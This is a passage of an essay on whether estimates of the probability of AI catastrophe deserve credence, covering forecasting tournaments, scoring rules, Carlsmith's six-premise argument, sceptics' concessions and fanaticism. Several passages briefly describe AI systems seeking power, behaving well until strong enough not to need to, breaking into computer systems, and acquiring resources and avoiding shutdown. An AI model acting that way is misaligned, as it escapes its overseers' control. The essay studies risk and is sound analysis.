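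titotal has another explanation for high answers. A man called Ed, who knows very little about volcanoes, is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed believed that he was being humble, but he had in effect assumed that anything he knew little about had at least a one in 20 chance of happening.

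Some of the AI researchers who wrote 5% after very little thought may have reasoned like Ed, but nobody has tested this. Geologists can tell Ed the right answer. If no one can do that for AI, we can suspect the researchers of the same mistake but can't show they made it.

### What a track record could show

A forecaster who can't explain his number might still ask people to trust it because he has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record would not make us expect aliens, because we don't think skill at predicting elections carries over to alien landings. They say the same of forecasters who have done well on elections and wars and then give a probability of extinction by AI.

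They add a separate, mathematical argument that track records can't reveal whether someone overestimates rare events. Forecasters are usually scored by a rule, such as the logarithmic score or the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave rain an 80% chance, she scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, when it rains, and ln 0.2, or −1.61, when it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

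Suppose that forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G knows the true probabilities too, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The two forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F has a 95% chance of getting the better score only after around a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion (10¹²) with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

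Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that F and G forecast different events. If F gets more unlucky coin tosses than G, her bad luck can easily outweigh her advantage in skill. But people in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both scores equally.

The effect on the numbers is easy to work out, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not do so, and the calculation here is not theirs. Let μ be F's average advantage per question and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on a question. With a normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead after

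N = (1.645 × σ / μ)²

questions. With the logarithmic score, μ is about 0.000025. If F and G answer different questions, σ is about 0.71, so N is about two billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million leaves out constant factors.) If they answer the same questions, μ stays the same but σ drops to about 0.005, and N is about 108,000.

A tournament could also include only questions about unlikely events. If every true probability is below 1%, F's average advantage is a hundred times larger, at 0.0025, and σ is about 0.05.

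| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same for both, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same for both, all true probabilities below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low because each depends on the few rare events that actually occur, and the normal approximation is rough with so few. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives roughly 140,000 and 1,400.

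A bigger overestimate is easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If she were right, about three should happen. Almost certainly none will, an outcome that would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) if her estimates were correct. A forecasting site could plausibly ask 300 such questions.

So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate this part of their case. Detecting whether a forecaster exaggerates rare events is hard, but possible with the right questions. Those questions would have to be about things like earthquakes, coups and bank failures, since only those get settled within a few years. A forecaster who passed the test would have shown that she doesn't exaggerate rare events in general, but she might still be badly wrong about AI, just as the election forecaster was about aliens. The objection that skill may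 not carry over is therefore the stronger of the two, and it doesn't need the example of F and G.

### How the tournament's forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, which made it possible to check the participants' short-range accuracy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) summarises the results, and the institute's longer report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the details.

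Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Language models did better than most participants expected on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Averaged over the three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

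These four results are closely related, so they are nearer to one surprise than to four, and they don't establish that superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they actually did. Experts overestimated this by more than superforecasters did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

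The surprise about AI does weaken one reason for a low estimate. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% mainly because she thought powerful AI was a long way off should probably reconsider. But if she expected powerful AI to arrive soon and be easy to control, an AI's gold medal in mathematics gives her no reason to change her mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The reply from estimates would have gained support if the most accurate forecasters had been the most worried, and the objection about size if they had been the least worried. As it is, nobody can use these results to say which side to trust about extinction. The results don't show that the estimates are worthless, since 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship.

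The accuracy results also limit how much credibility the participants can claim. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. That kind of success doesn't help in estimating the risk of extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change will be right about human survival until humans go extinct.

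The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that combining forecasts would improve estimates of extinction risk, because most forecasters might share the same biases. This result supports combining forecasts on ordinary questions, but it doesn't remove the problem of shared errors about AI.

More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. We will then know more about who understands the pace of AI, but still not whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

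### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are not only unreliable but probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that may reasonably fear that it will change the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, so it may attract people who were already worried. Because little new evidence arrives that could settle the matter, forecasters may keep the opinions they started with.

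These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the size of any of these effects. The median estimate was 5% among AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject, so campaigners probably did not produce the figure. The whole profession could still believe too readily in the power of AI.

Scoring rules give forecasters another reason to avoid very low probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities therefore does well to avoid the lowest ones. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.34%, although the middle figure is only 0.01%.

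Her 0.34% isn't inflated. If she were unsure in exactly this way about many different risks, and her uncertainty were well judged, about 0.34% of them would happen. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs that figure rather than the middle one, so the scoring rule gave her an incentive to report the right number.

The tournament did not apply this rule to extinction anyway, but rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor make the better point about that method that the published medians now give everyone an obvious starting number. Future forecasts could cluster around 3% and 0.38% without anyone having learned anything. titotal describes how the same thing might happen less formally, when a well-known thinker says 5% and others copy him until 5% is the moderate position, though 0.1% might have become the moderate position if he had said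 that instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that people who call for restrictions must justify the high estimates they rely on. That is a defensible rule about who has to argue first, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

A reader made a similar point in the first comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The reader asked how, if the forecasts are unreliable, they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

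They could answer that one can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A driver can know that worn tyres make a crash more likely without having any idea of the odds. But someone worried about AI could equally say that careful testing makes a catastrophe less likely, and decline to give a number. A person who calls a risk negligible, or an objector who calls it minute, is still judging its probability, and listeners may take either word to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

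### Giving reasons in place of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their estimates. In response, a defender can leave out the surveys and say why she thinks AI is dangerous. An objector who has no confidence in the estimators can then judge those reasons herself.

One short version of the argument includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Nothing in principle prevents people from building AI far more capable than themselves. Nobody can be confident that such AI is more than a decade away, or that humanity would survive for long once it existed. The danger therefore deserves research and precautions.

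The second of these claims often comes with a number, such as at least a 1% chance within five years, which critics dispute. They say that most decades in history bring no such breakthrough, so each new one starts with a probability far below 1%. They add that present systems lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Defenders reply that a decade isn't typical when progress is rapid, investments are very large, and several leading companies are trying to build such a machine. An objector can weigh this evidence without trusting anyone's p(doom), and may still refuse to turn it into an estimate of 1%.

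The claim about survival is different, because someone who objects that the estimates lack credibility seems to have accepted it already. If nobody can say how likely humanity is to survive superintelligent AI, nobody can be confident that it will. She might reply that we can't be confident, in this sense, about countless things. To resist the conclusion, she then has to explain why AI belongs with the far-fetched ones.

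*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper, reduces the argument for AI catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper mainly classifies the ways people might survive, which gives an objector a list of places where the argument could fail. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives another. Grace led the AI Impacts surveys, but her objections don't depend on them. For example, one step of the argument is that any superhuman AI system is likely to pursue goals, partly because systems that do so are commercially useful. Readers can judge this by considering how companies use AI, whatever the surveys found.

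Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a longer version of the argument, with the most explicit numbers. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What an objector could examine for herself |
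|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | The record of progress in AI |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Which kinds of system companies and governments find useful |
| AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but looks attractive to use | 40% | Experiments on training and controlling AI systems |
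| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Incidents, so far as small ones are a guide to large ones |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Very little direct evidence |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mainly her own values |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He warns readers not to rely on either figure. When he tried high and low values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also says that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues, who are "heavily selected" for concern about it.

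Long chains of probabilities can mislead, as titotal illustrates with the 2016 American election. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied the six probabilities together, which comes to just under 2%. But a candidate who gets through the early stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the later ones should rise. Carlsmith knows of this problem and gives a shorter version of his argument, with three premises, which also comes to about 5%. He says he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version, so the agreement is only a weak check on the longer one.

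Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that Carlsmith's six numbers are also feelings dressed up as numbers. But an objector can ignore his numbers and still consider his premises, whereas a survey median gives her no premises to consider. If she is willing to use her own numbers, she can also work out what a minute probability would require. If she accepts Carlsmith's figures for the first and last premises, she can reach one in a million only by giving the other four an average probability of less than 4% each, assuming the earlier premises are true. Someone might defend that, but they would need definite reasons for thinking that AI is easy to control or that people would stop it in time.

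New evidence usually bears on only one or two of the premises. Suppose that AI agents working on a limited task break into a computer system. An objector can confirm this from logs and the victim's account without believing in AI catastrophe. The incident would give some support to the fourth premise, since it would show systems in use doing harm that their developers didn't intend. It might also support the third, if the developers had tried and failed to prevent it. But breaking into a computer system isn't necessarily seeking power, and the damage would be far less than a trillion dollars.

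We would learn much less from it about the fifth premise, that such behaviour would grow until people had lost control for good. Carlsmith's reasons for taking this seriously include competition between developers and the possibility that an AI system would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. He also thinks people would have strong incentives to correct the problem before it went that far. Someone who doubts the credibility of catastrophe estimates could accept the first four premises on the evidence and still say that nobody knows how likely the fifth is.

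## Whether sceptics are bound by the probabilities they concede

A defender who can't persuade an objector to trust other people's estimates may still be able to use the objector's own. Many people who think fears about AI are exaggerated have estimated the probability of catastrophe, and some of their estimates are much higher than one in a billion. If an objector has said 0.4%, the defender can point out that this isn't minute. This argument doesn't need step 3 of the reply, the claim that the experts' and forecasters' estimates deserve credence, because it uses only the objector's estimate.

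### Arguing from the other person's answers

Aristotle's questioners argued this way when they refuted a thesis using its defender's own replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the replies didn't have to be true, or even widely believed. The refutation counted against the defender because he had granted them, and someone who would have answered differently could ignore it. It failed if the replies didn't prove what the questioner claimed, or if what they proved didn't contradict the thesis.

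In 1690 John Locke described this kind of argument as pressing someone with the consequences of his own principles or concessions, and called it *argumentum ad hominem*. Textbooks now use the phrase for attacks on the person, such as rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands because she once hunted without a licence. Locke's kind of argument can be fair, but he didn't think it led to knowledge, since you don't prove your own view by showing that someone else is wrong.

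Suppose an objector calls the danger from AI minute but has also put it at 0.4%. A defender who cites her figure doesn't beg the question against her, because she held it before the argument began and didn't infer it from the conclusion that concern about AI isn't a Pascal's mugging. To everybody else, the argument shows only that two of her opinions conflict. It gives them no reason to think 0.4% is right, and even she could resolve the conflict by giving up the figure.

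Charles Hamblin, who wrote an influential book on fallacies in 1970, imagined that each speaker in a discussion has a list of commitments. Whatever she states goes on her list, whether or not she believes it. In one of his systems, it also goes on the listener's list unless the listener immediately objects or asks for reasons. A speaker can remove an item from her own list by saying that she no longer holds it. The rule about listeners would be harsh in ordinary life, where a guest on a radio programme may not challenge the host's "even if it's only 1%" because she wants to talk about something else.

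In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished asserting a claim from conceding it. Someone who asserts a claim must defend it when challenged, while someone who concedes it only lets the other side use it as a premise. They thought that concessions should stand in a strict discussion, but that people in a more relaxed one may withdraw them, as long as anyone who withdraws a claim and keeps others that imply it deals with the inconsistency. Arguments about AI are nearly always of the relaxed kind, so an objector may take back her 0.4%, but she should also take back anything she based on it.

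### What a number commits its author to

People give numbers for different reasons, and a defender who quotes one has to know which kind it was.

| What the number is | Example | What it commits her to | When withdrawing it is evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere credence | "I'd put it at 0.5%" | Roughly that figure, and what follows from it and her other views | When her only reason is that she dislikes what follows |
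| A figure given under pressure | "If you insist, one in a million" | Very little, since she may have no basis for it | When she has since relied on it herself |
| A supposition for argument's sake | "Suppose it were 1%" | Only her claims about what would follow if it were true | When she keeps a conclusion that depends on it |
| An upper bound | "Surely less than 0.1%" | That the probability is no higher, with no limit on how low it may be | When she goes on calling the risk small |
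| A report of other people's views | "Superforecasters say about 0.4%" | That they did say it | When she has used their figure as evidence for her own case |

In Bostrom's story, for example, Pascal could have kept his wallet by withdrawing his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion, which he gave only because the mugger asked for a number.

Sincere credences are harder to withdraw, but an unwelcome consequence is sometimes a good reason to withdraw them. Suppose someone gives each of ten technologies a 1% chance per year of killing a million people. By her figures, we should have seen about five such disasters in the past fifty years. If we have seen none, she has evidence that her figures are too high.

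The case is different when the unwelcome consequence is that the government should spend more on AI safety, because the sceptic's dislike of the spending is no evidence that AI is safer than she thought. If she still rejects the conclusion, she should question the rule that leads from a 0.4% probability to the spending, and her objection is then to the form of the argument.

Evasion is easiest to spot when someone withdraws a number in one conversation and uses it again in the next. An objector might say "one in a billion" to close the subject, then, when the defender asks how she got that number, say that nobody can know the probability. She can switch objections, but she can't then go on relying on the one she dropped.

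A sceptic who gives a probability may also mean something different by it from what the defender assumes. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. If asked how confident she could be of a star, though, she might say 1/6, because she knows of only one star among the six sides. If asked how possible a star was, she might say 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. A person who says "0.1%" about AI catastrophe may mean any of the three, and only Plausibility would be an upper bound.

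### Sceptics who gave numbers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project with eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's earlier tournament, and had explained their forecasts well. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the new project, and the median worried participant worked 31.

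The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 1 in a billion | 3% |
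| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 1 in a million | 2% |
| Worried participants, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Worried participants, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

By the end, none of the sceptics' forecasts was below one in a million, the threshold that some people propose for "minute". One sceptic had raised a forecast, but only to correct a typing error. The sceptics had put so much work into their forecasts that these were probably sincere credences. If any of the eleven had called the risk minute, a defender could have answered by citing that person's own forecast.

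But the sceptics had joined the project because they disagreed with forecasts like 25%, and their own figures don't contradict that. Many of them found their own figures worryingly high. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. These sceptics are poor examples of people who make the Pascal objection, and a defender who says that "even the sceptics" concede one chance in 800 doesn't refute anything they claimed.

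Gus also said that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. His forecast is still his best estimate, even if he has little confidence in it. A defender can therefore quote him as saying that a 1% risk would be serious, but can't cite him as vouching for anyone's ability to measure that risk.

The figures also depend heavily on which outcome the question described. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, about eight times the figure for existential catastrophe. For the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% for a group of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Someone who reported only that even sceptics see a 30% chance of disaster would leave out that this figure covers a much longer period and a much wider range of harms.

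A low forecast may already assume the precautions that an objector wants to avoid. Sceptics and worried participants disagreed partly because they had different expectations of how well society would respond to the danger. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that even if we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the low risk would not be a reason to skip deflecting it. Similarly, a sceptic who says 0.1% because she expects careful regulation would presumably give a higher figure without it, and that higher figure is what matters for deciding whether to regulate.

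The participants also said in advance how certain events would change their forecasts. One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To show how informative such questions can be, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would move to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. Her figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%.

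A forecast of this kind limits what she can fairly take back. If the event happens and she stays at 1%, she needs to point to something she couldn't have allowed for beforehand, such as tests that were much easier than she expected. Otherwise she is withdrawing the concession just when it starts to matter. She can equally hold worried participants to their promises if the event doesn't happen.

Lohn uses the sceptics' initial 0.1% and the worried group's 25% to show how little we may learn about a person's opinion from a single number. He divides that opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1, and calculates the person's probability as C/(C + N). A sceptic could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, which gives 0.1%. A worried person could have C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998, which gives 25%. They would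 have equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they thought they had against one. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but he thinks the two groups probably also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

His formula also gives no defined probability for someone who claims to know nothing either way, because her C and N are both zero and zero divided by zero is undefined. An objector about credibility could use this to describe her own position.

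### LeCun's denials

People often summarise Yann LeCun's view as a probability of effectively zero for AI catastrophe. That would be a very strong claim, worth comparing with some of the things he has said.

When the *Wall Street Journal* asked Yann LeCun whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a longer answer in which he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with cars and aircraft, and says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity".

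These denials commit him to defending the view that the danger is very small, but not to a probability of exactly zero. Someone who says her train won't be late isn't claiming to be absolutely certain. Attacking LeCun's "will not" as a claim of perfect certainty would be a straw man. He has also called a "hard takeoff" utterly impossible, but that is a particular scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people in a very short time. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether he has ever actually said that there is no threat, or even that the risk is below 0.1%, and reads him as saying that the problem looks manageable and that people can reconsider later if things look bad.

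Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a remark by LeCun that comes closer to an estimate. He says that any guess about the probability is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This sets only an upper bound. If he thought a nuclear holocaust had a 1% chance, the remark would put AI doom well below 1%, but one in a thousand and one in a billion would both fit. A defender who replied that LeCun ranks AI alongside nuclear war would be treating this upper bound as a lower bound.

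LeCun can judge one event less likely than another without being able to put a number on either. He might reason that thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, while nobody has built the dangerous AI. But in making that comparison he claims to know something about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so he can't dismiss every high estimate merely on the grounds that nobody knows anything about the subject. He has to argue that his reasons for a low estimate are better than other people's reasons for a high one.

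### What Narayanan and Kapoor grant

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all the available estimates as a basis for policy, but two of their remarks can look like concessions. One is that anyone who does rely on the tournament's figures should use the forecasting experts' rather than the AI experts'. A defender might therefore say that even these critics accept the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor rank forecasting experts' estimates of AI catastrophe above those of AI experts, but this doesn't commit them to either set of probabilities. They compare the two sources without giving weight to either, and they add that the forecasting experts' figures may also be vast overestimates. They base the ranking on research in which specialists forecast less well than people trained in forecasting. A sceptic who agrees with them therefore can't appeal to LeCun's standing as an AI expert to dismiss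 the superforecasters.

The other remark concerns Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, or about one in 6,700, which is still far from tiny. But they are only discussing who counts as a techno-optimist, and someone who put the probability at one in a billion would count too. They don't call themselves techno-optimists or say that the probability is one in 6,700.

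Khan did give a figure of her own, 15%, and the other participants in the debate can ask her about it. If she had meant only that catastrophe was unlikely, she could fairly withdraw the figure once she learned how others understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor tell the story because people read the same number so differently.

Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast because the question defined parity as performance on graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think such performance is little evidence of whether AI can replace workers. Quoting their agreement as a concession that human-level AI is almost certain would therefore be using "parity" in two senses.

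They make one conditional concession to the argument. Near the start of the essay they write that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. They don't accept that estimate, but having said what would follow from it, they can't easily join the people who object to the argument's form whatever the number is. A defender who persuaded them that the risk was 10% could hold them to treating it as a top priority.

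### One sceptic's number and another's silence

An argument from concessions works only against the person who made them. If one sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.4%, another can put it at zero, or refuse to give a number, without contradicting herself, even if both think the warnings are exaggerated.

Defenders are most likely to forget this when the number is a group's median. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median of 0.12% was the middle of eleven forecasts, which ranged from one in a million to 2%, a factor of 20,000. Even the other members of the group had not agreed to 0.12%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related mistake, the fallacy of division, such as inferring that each member of a team is excellent because the team is.

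Treating sceptics as a single opponent can also make them look inconsistent when no individual sceptic is. If one says the probability is small and another says it is unknowable, a defender might complain that "the sceptics" can't make up their minds. Critics make the same mistake when they attribute Bostrom's calculation about trillions of digital minds to everyone who works on AI safety.

The second sceptic might still learn something from the first one's 0.4%. Courts often give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, and a figure from someone who would like to dismiss the danger has a similar advantage, because nobody can suspect her of inflating it to alarm people. But the defender is now citing one person's estimate as evidence to another, so the argument again depends on step 3. An objector who thinks that worried people exaggerate should take some notice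 of the 0.4%, but one who thinks that nobody can estimate the probability has no more reason to trust a sceptic's number than a believer's.

The second sceptic can also commit herself by citing someone else's figure. If she argues that the superforecasters have the best judgement, so the risk is well under 1%, she has accepted their judgement as evidence. She can't then call it worthless when the defender replies that their estimate, 0.38%, is about one in 260.

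### Refusing to give a number

An objector who has never given a number still has to decide what to do about AI, and some people think that her decisions reveal a probability that a defender could use. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people who think about complex topics are "implicitly making and relying on forecasts". He points out that people who hold a congressional hearing on AI risk are already assuming that the risk is big enough to matter, though hardly anyone says what probability they are starting from.

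We can sometimes work such a number out. Suppose a town refuses to spend £1 million on a barrier that would certainly prevent a flood costing £100 million. If the councillors care only about the expected cost, they must think that the flood has less than a 1% chance of happening. More generally, let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Someone who refuses the precaution on these grounds must believe that

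p < C / (r × L)

If the barrier removes only a tenth of the risk, the same refusal shows only that p is below 10%, and if the councillors think the barrier is useless, the refusal shows nothing about p. The refusal sets a limit on p × r, the difference-making probability, rather than on p itself. Many people who oppose restrictions on AI doubt that the restrictions would work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to increase the risk, which would make r negative, so their opposition doesn't reveal a low p.

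A refusal also gives only an upper limit on the objector's probability, and the defender needs a lower one to show that she doesn't really think the probability is minute. A lower limit has to come from a precaution she accepts. If she would pay for research whose only use was to prevent human extinction by AI, she must think the research has some reasonable chance of mattering. But most precautions have other uses. She might support safety tests for AI systems because she is worried about fraud or ordinary accidents, in which case her support wouldn't show how likely she thinks extinction is.

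Inferring a sceptic's probability from her decisions assumes that she chooses by multiplying probabilities by stakes. A sceptic who objects to the form of the argument rejects that way of choosing, so a defender who makes this inference begs the question against her. She may turn down the precaution because she thinks people shouldn't act on such calculations, whatever the probability.

Someone who objects on grounds of credibility can reply that her credence is imprecise, covering a range such as one in a billion to 5%, so her choices don't rest on a single number. She then has to explain how she decides whether to take a precaution that looks worthwhile at the top of the range and pointless at the bottom.

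## Whether the objection is to the form of the reasoning

Someone who objects to the form of the reasoning would reject the case for acting on AI catastrophe whether the estimate was 0.4% or 10%, because her complaint is about how people use the number. She may object that the stakes are so large that the probability stops mattering, that people are using the wrong probability, or that a number with so little evidence behind it shouldn't go into the calculation at all. Citing a survey result can answer some versions of these complaints but is irrelevant to others.

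### Stakes that swamp the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that cost-benefit analysis is a principled way to make decisions, and that a 10% chance of an outcome can count as a tenth of that outcome. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say the analysis goes wrong when people count every life that might ever have followed, including simulated ones, as lost to extinction. The loss is then so large that preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction is. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, and think it drives some people's conviction that AI risk should be society's first concern.

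In an argument like this, the stakes are so large that the conclusion would still follow if the probability were cut by almost any amount. The view behind it, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize large enough that having that chance of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives an example called Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation would have a minute chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Even if the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson's own intuition is against it, but he argues that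 the alternatives are worse.

He begins with evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a one-in-100 chance of being false as on one with a one-in-a-million chance. Many patients considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the feeling that the donor must be wrong to choose the research. They also give a reason to distrust the feeling that a 0.38% chance of extinction is practically nothing.

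Another of his arguments proceeds in small steps. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, and we offer her a 90% chance of saving ten instead. If she accepts, we offer an 81% chance of saving a hundred, and keep cutting the probability by a tenth and multiplying the number of lives by ten. Each trade looks attractive by itself, but after 328 of them she has less than one chance in a quadrillion of saving anybody.

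In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that everyone has to choose between three unwelcome responses to a series like this. A reckless person takes every trade. A timid person refuses at some point, and so turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a slight drop in probability. A third person approves of each trade but still prefers the start to the finish, so her preferences are inconsistent, like those of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea.

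One way to be timid is to let extra lives count for less as the total grows, so that no prize can be worth more than some ceiling. Oddly, the value of saving more people then depends on how much good the world already contains, including the good in the lives of people in ancient Egypt. A donor choosing between malaria nets and research might first need to know how well those people lived. Wilkinson defends this objection to timidity against recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

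In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends the timid policy of treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the prize. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". The policy is called Nicolausian discounting, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the name to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the policy in 1714.

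Deciding which probabilities to ignore is hard. Pruss's *How to discount small probabilities* (2022) describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some huge limit, such as a trillion, and pays the player that many dollars. With that limit, every outcome has a chance of about one in a trillion. Someone who ignored them all would see no reason to play, though she would almost certainly win a fortune. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that discounters need a way to separate harmless cases like this from muggings, and that one kind of procedure for doing so leads back to fanatical verdicts.

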